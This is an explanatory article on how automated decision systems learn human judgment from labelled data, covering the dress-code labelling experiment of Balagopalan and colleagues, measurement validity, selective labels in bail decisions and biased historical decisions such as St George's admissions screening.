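# How well automated decision systems reproduce human judgment, and how labelling questions shape their training data

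## How decision systems learn to judge from labelled examples

An automated decision system is a computer program that sorts cases under a rule, as a moderator, exam invigilator or clerk otherwise would. Platforms use such systems to decide whether a comment is abusive, universities to flag odd behaviour in online exams, and lenders to assess applicants. To build most of these programs, developers collect examples, ask people to label each one, and fit a statistical model to the labels, rather than writing a definition of abuse or cheating by hand. How closely the model matches human judgment therefore depends a good deal on the labels people gave and the question they thought they were answering.

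A school might want software to check photographs of outfits against its dress code. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote such a code for an experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms*. An outfit breaks the code if it has at least one of three features: high skin exposure; text, graphics or any image; or short shorts or a short skirt.

### From pictures to a classifier

Balagopalan and colleagues took 2,000 photographs from two public fashion collections, blurred the faces, and recruited people to label them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each photograph is an item, each answer about it, such as "violation" or "no violation", is a label, and the person who gives the answer is an annotator. Twenty annotators labelled every item for each version of the question, which shows how much people differ. Many widely used datasets hide this because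 they have only a handful of labels per item. The team treated an item as contested when at least 20% of its factual labels (a term explained below) disagreed with the rest.

The team then used about 60% of the pictures as a training set to teach the model and 10% as a validation set for choosing technical settings. They held back the remaining 30% until the end as a test set, to see how the model does on pictures it has never processed. Test pictures also need labels, and if the people labelling them are asked the wrong question, a model can score well on the test and still differ from the people whose judgment it is supposed to reproduce.

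A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. For the pictures, the team used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained on a large public photo collection. It gives each photograph a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "violation". During training, each labelled photograph adds a penalty, which is −log *p* if the label is "violation" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is not. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty.

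Balagopalan and colleagues trained their classifier on every individual label rather than on majority votes. If a share *s* of annotators called a picture a violation, its average penalty is −*s* log *p* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when the score *p* equals *s*. A picture that 14 of 20 people called a violation therefore pulls the score towards 0.7. The network estimates the share for a new picture from the labels of similar pictures, so anything that makes annotators more likely to answer "violation" also raises the classifier's scores.

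This procedure never uses the text of the dress code. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that its older safety classifiers never receive the policy either, and have to infer it from what the items labelled unsafe have in common. The inference can only be as good as the labels. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between labels and policy in Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Its public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion, but its annotation scheme let annotators apply the label on either ground alone. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore enter the training data as toxic, even though it fell outside the definition.

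### Scores, thresholds and errors

A school needs a verdict, a yes-or-no judgment of whether an outfit broke the dress code, because it cannot act on a score such as 0.63. It therefore needs a verdict threshold, the score at which "no violation" becomes "violation". The term also refers to the share of annotators who must see a violation before the item counts as a violation.

A false positive is an item that the system calls a violation and the human reference judgment does not. A false negative is the reverse. Suppose the test set holds 600 pictures, of which people judged 150 to be violations. With invented but plausible figures, two thresholds might give this:

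| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the system calls violations | 180 | 110 |
| Of these, people agree on | 120 | 90 |
| False positives | 60 | 20 |
| False negatives | 30 | 60 |
| Share of all 600 pictures judged correctly | 85% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system is harsher than the people, finding 180 violations where they found 150. At 0.7 it is more lenient. Overall accuracy is nearly the same at both thresholds, but the system wrongly accuses three times as many pupils at 0.5 as at 0.7.

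Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers turned Perspective's scores into toxic-or-not labels at ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7, and often did not report them. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that 70% of comments with that score on a real site are toxic. The scores also changed between versions of the service. When another group rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

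### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two annotators, or between a classifier and a person, can flatter them. If violations are rare, two people who answer "no violation" almost every time will agree almost every time, whatever they were looking at. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "violation". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

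Suppose two annotators label 100 outfits. Both answer "violation" on 20 and both answer "no violation" on 60, so pₒ is 0.80. The first called 35 outfits violations in all and the second 25. Chance agreement is then 0.35 × 0.25 for "violation" plus 0.65 × 0.75 for "no violation", or 0.575, and kappa is 0.225 / 0.425, about 0.53. If each annotator instead called only five outfits violations, with no overlap between them, they would still agree on 90 outfits, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

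Kappa doesn't show whether a classifier is harsher or more lenient than a person. Swapping the two annotators in the first example leaves kappa at 0.53. A classifier that finds 35 violations where a person finds 25 therefore gets the same kappa as one that finds 25 where the person finds 35. Measuring harshness requires counting the errors in each direction separately.

### Two ways to obtain a violation label

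The school can get its labels in two ways, and Balagopalan and colleagues used both. In the first, annotators saw a picture under the heading "We would like you to identify some attributes of..." and answered three yes-or-no questions about whether skin exposure was high, whether there was text or an image, and whether there were short shorts or a short skirt. They did not see the dress code or any mention of violations. A program then applied the rule, counting the picture as a violation for that annotator if they answered "yes" to any question. This produces a factual label, which the team calls "descriptive".

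Annotators on the second route read the dress code and answered directly whether the outfit violated it. This yes-or-no answer is a normative label. They then marked which of the three features justified their answer.

Both routes use the same photographs but differ in framing, which is what the annotator learns about the purpose of the question and how the answer will be used. Framing is one part of task design, along with wording, instructions, examples, question order and screen layout.

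People asked for a verdict find fewer violations than people asked about the features, although the two routes should in principle give the same labels. The code defines a violation as the presence of at least one of three banned features, so someone who knows the code should find a violation if they consider a skirt short or see either of the other features, and no violation otherwise. This holds even though people differ over how short "short" is. If half of them would call a certain skirt short, and nothing else in the picture is banned, half should find a violation.

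A developer may still prefer factual labels because they are cheaper to collect. Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that the normative task took longer, and they paid annotators slightly more for it. The larger saving comes from reuse. If the school lifts its ban on printed text, a programmer can delete one condition and quickly recompute every factual label, whereas the old verdicts were judgments under a code that no longer exists. Often somebody else has already paid for the answers. Developers commonly repurpose factual labels gathered for one model to train another that judges violations, as Zewe wrote in *Study*, an MIT news article about the experiment.

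Factual labels can also seem more objective. A question about a hemline seems to leave less room for prejudice than a verdict on the person wearing it, and each automated decision comes with a reason. Balagopalan and colleagues warn of "a false promise of objectivity", and the dress code gives their warning some support, because how much exposed skin counts as "high" is already a matter of opinion.

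It is uncertain how many systems in use rely on factual labels. The team strongly suspects that the practice is standard, and points to software for checking clothing on construction sites, online toxicity detection (including Perspective), and exam proctoring. But companies disclose little about their labelling, and the team found no public example of a system that automates verdicts from factual labels alone.

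### Judging from a written rule

A developer can avoid building a training set by giving the written rule to a large language model, which has already learned from vast amounts of text to follow instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) names this approach and contrasts it with the older pipeline, in which annotators follow guidelines to label the data used to train a model. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input is a single text that joins a task instruction, the policy and the content. The output is a probability that the content violates the policy. The school would submit its dress code and a photograph to a model that accepts images, and could later remove the ban on printed text by deleting that line from the dress code.

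The prompt now takes the place of the labelling instructions, and the same choice arises in writing it. The school can ask the model three questions about features and have a program apply the code to the answers, or it can give the model the code and ask for a verdict.

Wording matters here as well. Palla and colleagues note that changing paragraphs into bullet points, or altering the punctuation, can shift a model's answers, and that there is no longer a large body of labels to average out such quirks. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that small changes to a policy's wording can reverse decisions on the same content. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) argue that a written policy cannot fully determine how a model applies it. OpenAI, which promotes the method's flexibility, concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good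 labels can still do better, and that running a reasoning model over every post takes a lot of time and computing power.

Human labels are still used when a model is given a written policy to apply. Palla and colleagues suggest comparing the model's decisions with human-labelled cases or expert judgments to check whether a prompt conveys the policy as intended. OpenAI trained its internal policy-reading tool by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

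### Where such systems are in use

At its peak, the comment moderation service Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends after 31 December and the company offers no help with migration. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users looking for a replacement are advised to use general language models.

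Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is making a similar move on a far larger scale. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on advanced AI, while people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies the new tools as language models. By June, AI was handling half of content review, and Meta wanted it to handle 90% by the end of the year, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% target applies only to some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

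Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the training data for Meta's models included past decisions by human reviewers on appeals. Those reviewers were applying a rule, so at least part of the data came from the normative route. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) quotes employees who told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. It also quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. In that reply, Meta did not say who decided what counted as a mistake.

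In exam proctoring, a person still makes the final decision, at least formally. The University of Florida's *Online Proctoring* describes two services, Honorlock and Proctorio, that mainly use AI to flag questionable behaviour during a test. The university made Proctorio an option from the autumn of 2026 and leaves faculty to decide whether a violation occurred. Proctorio likewise states that its system flags events and makes no decisions. The software reports something like a factual answer, perhaps that a second device seems to be in use, and an instructor makes the judgment. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* requires instructors to review the flagged activity in context.

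## Deciding which human judgment the system should reproduce

Before the school writes a labelling question, it has to decide whose judgment its dress-code software should match. It could use the punishments its teachers gave in past years. It could ask parents which outfits they personally find unsuitable, train annotators to apply a long written code consistently, or show the photographs to a group of teachers and ask each for a verdict. Organisations that make predictions can also use actual outcomes, because a lender eventually learns who repaid and a court learns who came back for trial.

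| Target | What the labels record | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past official decisions | What officials did | Already on file, from real cases with real stakes | Carries over the officials' prejudices |
| Later outcomes | What happened afterwards | Can expose mistakes in human judgment | Often a stand-in for the thing meant, and missing for some people |
| Annotators' personal opinions | What each person thinks | Shows where people differ | Applies no common standard |
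| One written policy | Whether an item fits detailed guidelines | Consistent and open to inspection | Guidelines have gaps and express one view |
| Verdicts by a chosen group | Whether those people find a violation | Asks for the judgment the system will make | Costly, and depends on who is in the group |

Developers often settle for whatever data they have. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose what a model should predict. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, cheap, usable elsewhere and easy to predict. If a model predicted one target badly, they might switch to another, so accuracy can improve because the target has changed.

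### Past decisions

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program that copied how its staff chose applicants to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, studied colleagues' choices and wrote the program to save work and remove inconsistencies. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

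The program inferred race from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record, and this may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the record of a parliamentary answer, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. The editorial stresses that the program added no new bias but reflected the panel's. The program would therefore have passed a test that measured only its agreement with the panel.

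Officials are also inconsistent. Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. Copying their decisions can help here, because a model fitted to thousands of them averages out some of the variation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained only to predict the judges' own release decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. But averaging cannot remove a prejudice that most of the officials share, because the model learns it as part of the pattern.

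### Later outcomes and what they stand for

A court that wants to predict whether a defendant will reoffend can look at what past defendants went on to do instead of what judges decided. But nobody records reoffending as such. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls something like the risk of reoffending a construct, which nobody can observe directly. Developers have to choose an observable proxy for it, and people easily forget that the two differ. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk for US courts, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years".

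Police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. If they missed offenders at random, rearrest would understate everyone's risk in the same proportion and still rank people correctly. But the chance of arrest varies a great deal by crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. A person who commits rape is therefore less than half as likely as one who commits aggravated assault to appear in the data as a reoffender, so a model trained on rearrest will underrate the danger from sex offenders.

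The label also depends on the city. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% of those in Nashville. If one man in each city commits a simple assault after release, both have reoffended, but the man in Nashville is about twice as likely to be labelled a reoffender.

It is harder to say how rearrest distorts comparisons between races. In the incidents that Fogliato and colleagues studied, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery (36% versus 19%) and aggravated assault (62% versus 44%), while the gaps for murder and rape were small. Much of the difference arose because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. But the same paper cites ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where officers go looking for violations.

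*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates a gap of 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method, in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. It treats this gap as a strong indication of racial bias in arrests, but the gap could also reflect differences between the defendants that the matching missed. The error in the labels seems to vary in size, and perhaps direction, with the offence and the place, so a developer cannot fix it with a single correction.

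Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar failure in healthcare. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but used models that predicted the cost of their care. A patient with poor access to doctors costs less than an equally ill patient with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

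To catch such mismatches, Jacobs and Wallach suggest checking first whether a measurement is reliable, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and then whether it is valid. They divide validity into seven parts:

- **Face validity:** the results look plausible. COMPAS scores probably do.
- **Content validity:** the proxy covers the whole of the construct and nothing else. Rearrest leaves out every crime without an arrest.
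- **Convergent validity:** the results agree with other, well-tested measures of the same thing. Agreement between two tools that both rely on arrests proves little.
- **Discriminant validity:** the results do not track something else, such as access to doctors.
- **Predictive validity:** the results relate as expected to facts left out of the measure, such as a patient's actual health.
- **Hypothesis validity:** the results support what researchers already know about the construct.
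- **Consequential validity:** the effects of using the measure are acceptable.

Each is a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that act as judges.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even with a perfect record of crimes, a court would not know how detained defendants would have behaved if a judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

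Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge, who has also seen them in court, releases the 60 who seem steadiest, and 12 of them (20%) fail to return for trial. A developer who has only the files cannot tell how many of the 40 jailed defendants would have failed to return. The developer might assume the same 20% rate, which is about right if the judge picked up nothing useful in court, but the true rate could be 50% if the judge was good at reading people.

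Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges, to whom courts assign cases at random. Some of the defendants a strict judge jails resemble defendants a lenient judge released, and the behaviour of those released suggests how the jailed defendants would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Crime here mostly meant failure to appear in court.

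These gains depend partly on what bail is meant to achieve. In a later analysis of the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occur was an improvement, but whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one weighs jailing people against misconduct.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoided part of the problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses age and criminal history. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

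Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, both sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Say it is 70 in every 100. If judges give signature bonds to 50 of those 70 without the tool and 53 with it, the number of people on whom they needlessly impose cash bail falls from 20 to 17. Nobody knows the real share, but the difference would still be three if it were 65 or 80 in every 100.

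In the trial's interim data, the recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judges and was harsher. In cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 195 times when the judge chose a signature bond, and the reverse happened 89 times. The result of comparing humans with an algorithm depends on the algorithm, so these findings need not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a more elaborate model and studied a different decision.

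Outcomes also cover only the predictive part of a judgment. A judge passing sentence considers what the offender deserves as well as what they might do next, and no later event shows whether the punishment fitted the crime. A dress code decision, such as whether a skirt is short, has no later outcome to check it against.

### Personal opinion or one written standard

When there is no outcome to measure, the developer has to ask people for their judgment. People disagree about what a term such as "hateful" means, as well as about particular cases. Jacobs and Wallach call such terms essentially contested, and advise anyone who measures one to state which meaning they are using.

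Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should choose openly between two paradigms. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own opinions, and the labels work like a detailed survey. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs labels of this kind. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators set their opinions aside and apply one view set out in written guidelines, which is what a platform needs if it wants software to enforce its policy. Röttger and colleagues say that most datasets follow neither paradigm properly, so their labels mix personal opinion with half-specified rules.

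Collecting annotators' opinions can reveal patterns that a single standard would hide. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate a random comment as toxic. But a survey needs a representative sample, which requires many people per item. One project they mention collected labels from 641 annotators for only 15 posts. Developers also can't easily tell an unusual opinion from a careless answer. Taking a majority vote at the end discards the minority views that made the survey worthwhile.

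Written guidelines make disagreement between annotators easier to interpret, because it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that they are unclear. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. However, guidelines never cover every case, and someone has to decide whose view goes into them. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) warns that standardised labelling can overlook acceptable readings of a text. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually do not record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later trace a label to its reason.

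Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast with 200 Twitter posts from an existing hate speech collection. Three people had labelled each post before, and the team picked only posts on which they had split two to one, half with a majority for "hateful" and half against. They recruited 60 annotators in the UK through Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same posts in the same order:

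| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and ignore what others might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Be objective, ignore your feelings and use the detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.50% | 0.15 |

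The kappa here is Fleiss's version, which handles more than two annotators. The descriptive group's agreement was 73.90%, but its kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67%.

The control group is the most informative because it answered the same question as the prescriptive group with only a short definition to go by, and it agreed no better than people giving personal opinions. The two low-agreement groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The detailed guidelines therefore accounted for most of the increase in agreement, and asking about "criteria" did little by itself. The size of the effect might differ in an ordinary collection, since the team deliberately chose posts that had already divided people. High agreement also does not make the labels right, because twenty people can apply a bad guideline very consistently.

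### Whether "meets the criteria" asks for a verdict

Balagopalan and colleagues, who ran the dress-code experiment, cite this work with approval but argue that both of its paradigms collect facts. In their view, a person who uses their own opinion or a set of guidelines to say whether a post is hateful reports a subjective fact about the post, and nobody has asked them whether it breaks a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues call all such answers "descriptive", whereas Röttger and colleagues use that word only for personal opinions.

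The wording of the prescriptive question gives the claim some support. "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" asks whether a post belongs in a category, and doesn't mention a website, ban or penalty. If a platform's rule is "no hate speech", hate speech is the feature named in the rule, and a program could record each "yes" as a violation.

Still, annotators do much of what a judge does, since they weigh the post against a set of criteria and give one overall answer. This is closer to judging whether an outfit violates the dress code than to answering separate questions about skin, text and skirts. "Hate speech" is also an accusation in ordinary English, and many annotators will know that platforms remove it. If they have that in mind, they are in effect judging whether the post breaks a rule.

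Balagopalan and colleagues are on firm ground about the literal wording, but they go too far in extending the point to the whole prescriptive paradigm. Röttger and colleagues define that paradigm by its aim of encoding one view, and a leading example is a platform that needs labels in line with its content policy. Nothing in the definition prevents the platform from asking whether a post breaks the policy. A developer has to choose both whose standard applies and whether to ask for a feature or a verdict:

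| | Annotator's own standard | One written standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature** | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? |
| **Verdict** | Do you think the site should remove this post? | Does this post break the site's rule against hate speech? |

Researchers could test how much the choice between the two questions in the right-hand column matters by having two groups label the same posts with the same guidelines, each group answering a different question, and comparing how many violations they find. Neither paper includes this comparison. Röttger and colleagues report how much annotators agreed, but not how many posts each group called hateful, so their results do not show which wording leads annotators to find more violations. In the dress-code experiment, people asked for verdicts found fewer violations than people asked about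 features, which is a reason to expect a difference here too.

If a system will give verdicts under a rule, direct verdicts are the closest match to its job. The developer must then decide who gives them. Balagopalan and colleagues expect verdicts to vary between groups, cultures, places and times, and note that their own annotators, all from Mechanical Turk, may vary less than a wider pool would.

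*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes research on cyberbullying in which outside annotators were less likely than the people who wrote the posts to notice implicit references to bullying. Bhandari recommends annotators with first-hand experience where their own understanding matters, and considers outsiders acceptable where a precise codebook leaves little to interpret. For the dress code, this suggests having teachers who know the school do the labelling if "high skin exposure" is to mean what it means there. Pupils might reasonably want a say as well.

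### Copying biased judgment

The St George's case is a strong argument against reproducing human judgment at all, because a system that faithfully copies a discriminatory panel will also discriminate, and do so faster. A developer might therefore prefer to predict facts or outcomes, but these can also introduce bias, as rearrest records show. Balagopalan and colleagues propose collecting new judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias, then training on those instead of on historical decisions.

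At St George's, this might have meant giving trained readers a set of old applications with the name, sex and place of birth removed. Each reader would score the applications alone, against published criteria. The school would compare the scores of men and women, and of different ethnic groups, before using any scores as labels. It would need each applicant's ethnic origin, which the application form did not record. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about it.

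Balagopalan and colleagues accept that this would cost much more than using decisions already on file. It would also leave some clues, since a school or a hobby can suggest an applicant's sex or background. In work cited by Röttger and colleagues, prompts aimed at racial bias in hate speech labelling also reduced the bias without eliminating it. Hiding a characteristic can even do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that treating women like men in risk assessment may exaggerate women's likelihood of reoffending.

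It is harder to tell whether the new judgments are better. When the readers disagree with the actual panel, they may have avoided its prejudice, or they may lack useful information that the panel had. Bail research suggests that both can happen. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than an algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse (summarised in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Annotators who saw neither detail would avoid the worse judges' mistake but also lose the better judges' advantage.

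## An experiment comparing factual answers with direct verdicts

The dress-code photographs were one of four collections that Balagopalan and colleagues used to compare factual labels with direct verdicts. According to Zewe, the experiment grew out of another project, on how a model can justify its predictions. While gathering data for that project, the team noticed that people sometimes answered differently about the same item depending on whether they were asked to describe it or judge it.

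### Four invented rules

The team wrote four short codes modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet policies and forum guidelines. Each code lists three features, any one of which counts as a violation.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Source of the 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or any image; short shorts or a short skirt | Two collections of fashion photographs |
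| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | Mostly three collections of food photographs |
| Pets | The dog is large; it is not well groomed; it appears aggressive | Two collections of animal photographs |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or other sensitive characteristics; a threat to a person, group or organisation; obscene language | CivilComments, a public collection of online comments |

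The team avoided features that require specialist knowledge or a guess about somebody's state of mind. They asked about sugar rather than allergens, for example, and left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. They wanted features a model might plausibly learn to recognise, but left room for opinion by not specifying how big a large dog is in the pet code.

The two labelling methods were the same as for the outfits. One group reported features without seeing the rule, and a program used their answers to identify violations. A second group gave verdicts and then marked their reasons. Twenty people from each group labelled every item, which produced 40,000 judgments per group in each setting. A third group answered the factual questions with some added context.

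Altogether 3,373 people took part between May 2020 and July 2022. All lived in the United States or Canada, and clients on Mechanical Turk had approved more than 98% of their previous work. The team aimed to pay at least $12 an hour, and the labels cost about $23,800 before tax. Nobody could work in more than one group for the same setting, so each comparison is between different people and does not measure changes in any one person's judgment.

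### How far the labels differed

For each item, the team calculated the share of each group's 20 annotators whose answers amounted to a violation. If 12 people ticked at least one banned feature for a dog, its factual label is 60%. If 8 people in the other group said the dog broke the pet code, its normative label is 40%, and the gap is 20 percentage points.

On average, factual labels were higher than normative labels in all four settings. The gap was under 8 points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Out of every 20 annotators, fewer than two more reported a violation when asked the factual question about an average outfit or comment, and three or four more did for an average meal or dog. In statistical tests, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000 in every setting.

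Balagopalan and colleagues also report the mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each gap. It was about 10 points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. If the factual label is 20 points higher for one dog and 10 points lower for another, the average gap is 5 points but the mean absolute difference is 15.

The mean absolute difference exaggerates the effect of the question, because it would be above zero even if the question had no effect. Suppose a fifth of all people would call an outfit a violation. Two random groups of 20 people, asked the same question, would still differ by about 10 points on average because of who happened to be in each group. These chance differences largely cancel out in the ordinary average, so the figures of under 8 and 15 to 20 points are better measures of the question's effect.

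Annotators in the factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than those who had first given a verdict. People judging dogs against the pet code were less likely to find a violation and generally less likely to mark the features it bans.

To see which items changed, the team tested each one separately with Boschloo's exact test, which compares two proportions in small groups. The labels differed significantly for 3.5% of comments, the lowest figure, and 37.8% of meals, the highest. With only 20 people on each side, the test misses moderate gaps. For an item in the middle of the range, the difference must be roughly 14 people versus 7 to be significant, so the question may have affected many more meals than the 37.8% suggests. Chance alone can also produce significant differences for up to 5% of items, so the evidence of an effect on comments comes from the average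 gap, not from the 3.5%.

Differences were generally more common among contested items, where at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. The share of these items with significantly different labels reached 63.3% for meals. This makes sense because the question can make little difference in obvious cases. Hardly anyone will find a dress-code violation in a suit jacket and full-length trousers, however the question is worded. Comments were again the exception. Labels differed significantly for 4.9% of uncontested comments, compared with 3.5% of all comments, so the share for contested comments must have been below 3.5%.

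The gap also persisted when the team varied the verdict threshold.

### Ruling out simpler causes

The group that judged violations had context that the group that reported features lacked. Someone who knows that an outfit is for the office may interpret "high skin exposure" differently from someone who imagines a night out. To test whether context affected the factual answers, the third group answered the factual questions but was told that the purpose was to evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", or whether a comment was "respectful".

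Their labels still differed significantly from the verdicts in all four settings. For meals and pets, which had the largest gaps, the context did not significantly change the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items on which factual answers and verdicts differed significantly, from about 4% to 10%. The two still differed on up to half of contested items.

These results make it unlikely that missing context caused the gap. But the third group learned only the setting, not the rule, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of being asked to enforce it. A group that read the full pet code and then answered only the three factual questions would have helped separate the two effects.

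The team also reworded the verdict question to ask whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it. They did this in case the word "violation" put people off or some people tended to answer "yes" to everything. The change made no significant difference.

The team also checked whether the order of the questions mattered, because earlier research on jurors had suggested that asking about the facts first can change a verdict. Verdicts that people gave before marking the features did not differ significantly from those they gave afterwards. Both this check and the "compliance" check used a representative subsample of the items, which made them more likely to miss a real difference, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

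Demographic differences between annotators do not seem to explain the gap either. It remained after the team controlled for them, though only some annotators had provided this information. For example, 140 of the 439 annotators in the factual group for clothing reported their gender. Prejudice against protected groups is also an unlikely cause, since the gap was largest for meals and dogs.

### What the "any feature" rule adds

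The method for combining three answers into one label could produce a gap even if both groups were equally strict. Suppose a dog has none of the three banned features, but a factual annotator wrongly ticks each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the annotator avoids all three with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the program records a violation 27.1% of the time. An annotator who answers a single question about the pet code, and is also wrong 10% of the time, records a violation only 10% of the time.

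| Wrong answers per question | Violations from three factual answers | Violations from one verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.5% | 4% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 10% | 17.1 points |
| 22% | 52.5% | 22% | 30.5 points |

The gap depends on the errors being independent. If the same careless people wrongly tick all three features, the factual route also gives 10% in the second row. If no one wrongly ticks more than one, it gives 30%.

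Missed features do little to offset this. Suppose a dog is large but has neither of the other banned features, and annotators get each question wrong 10% of the time. The program still records a violation 91.9% of the time, because annotators who miss the dog's size sometimes wrongly tick another feature. With a single verdict, the violation is recorded 90% of the time.

Honest disagreement should raise or lower both labels equally, so it does not create a gap between them. The arithmetic produces a gap only when people ticking features make mistakes that would not carry over into an overall verdict.

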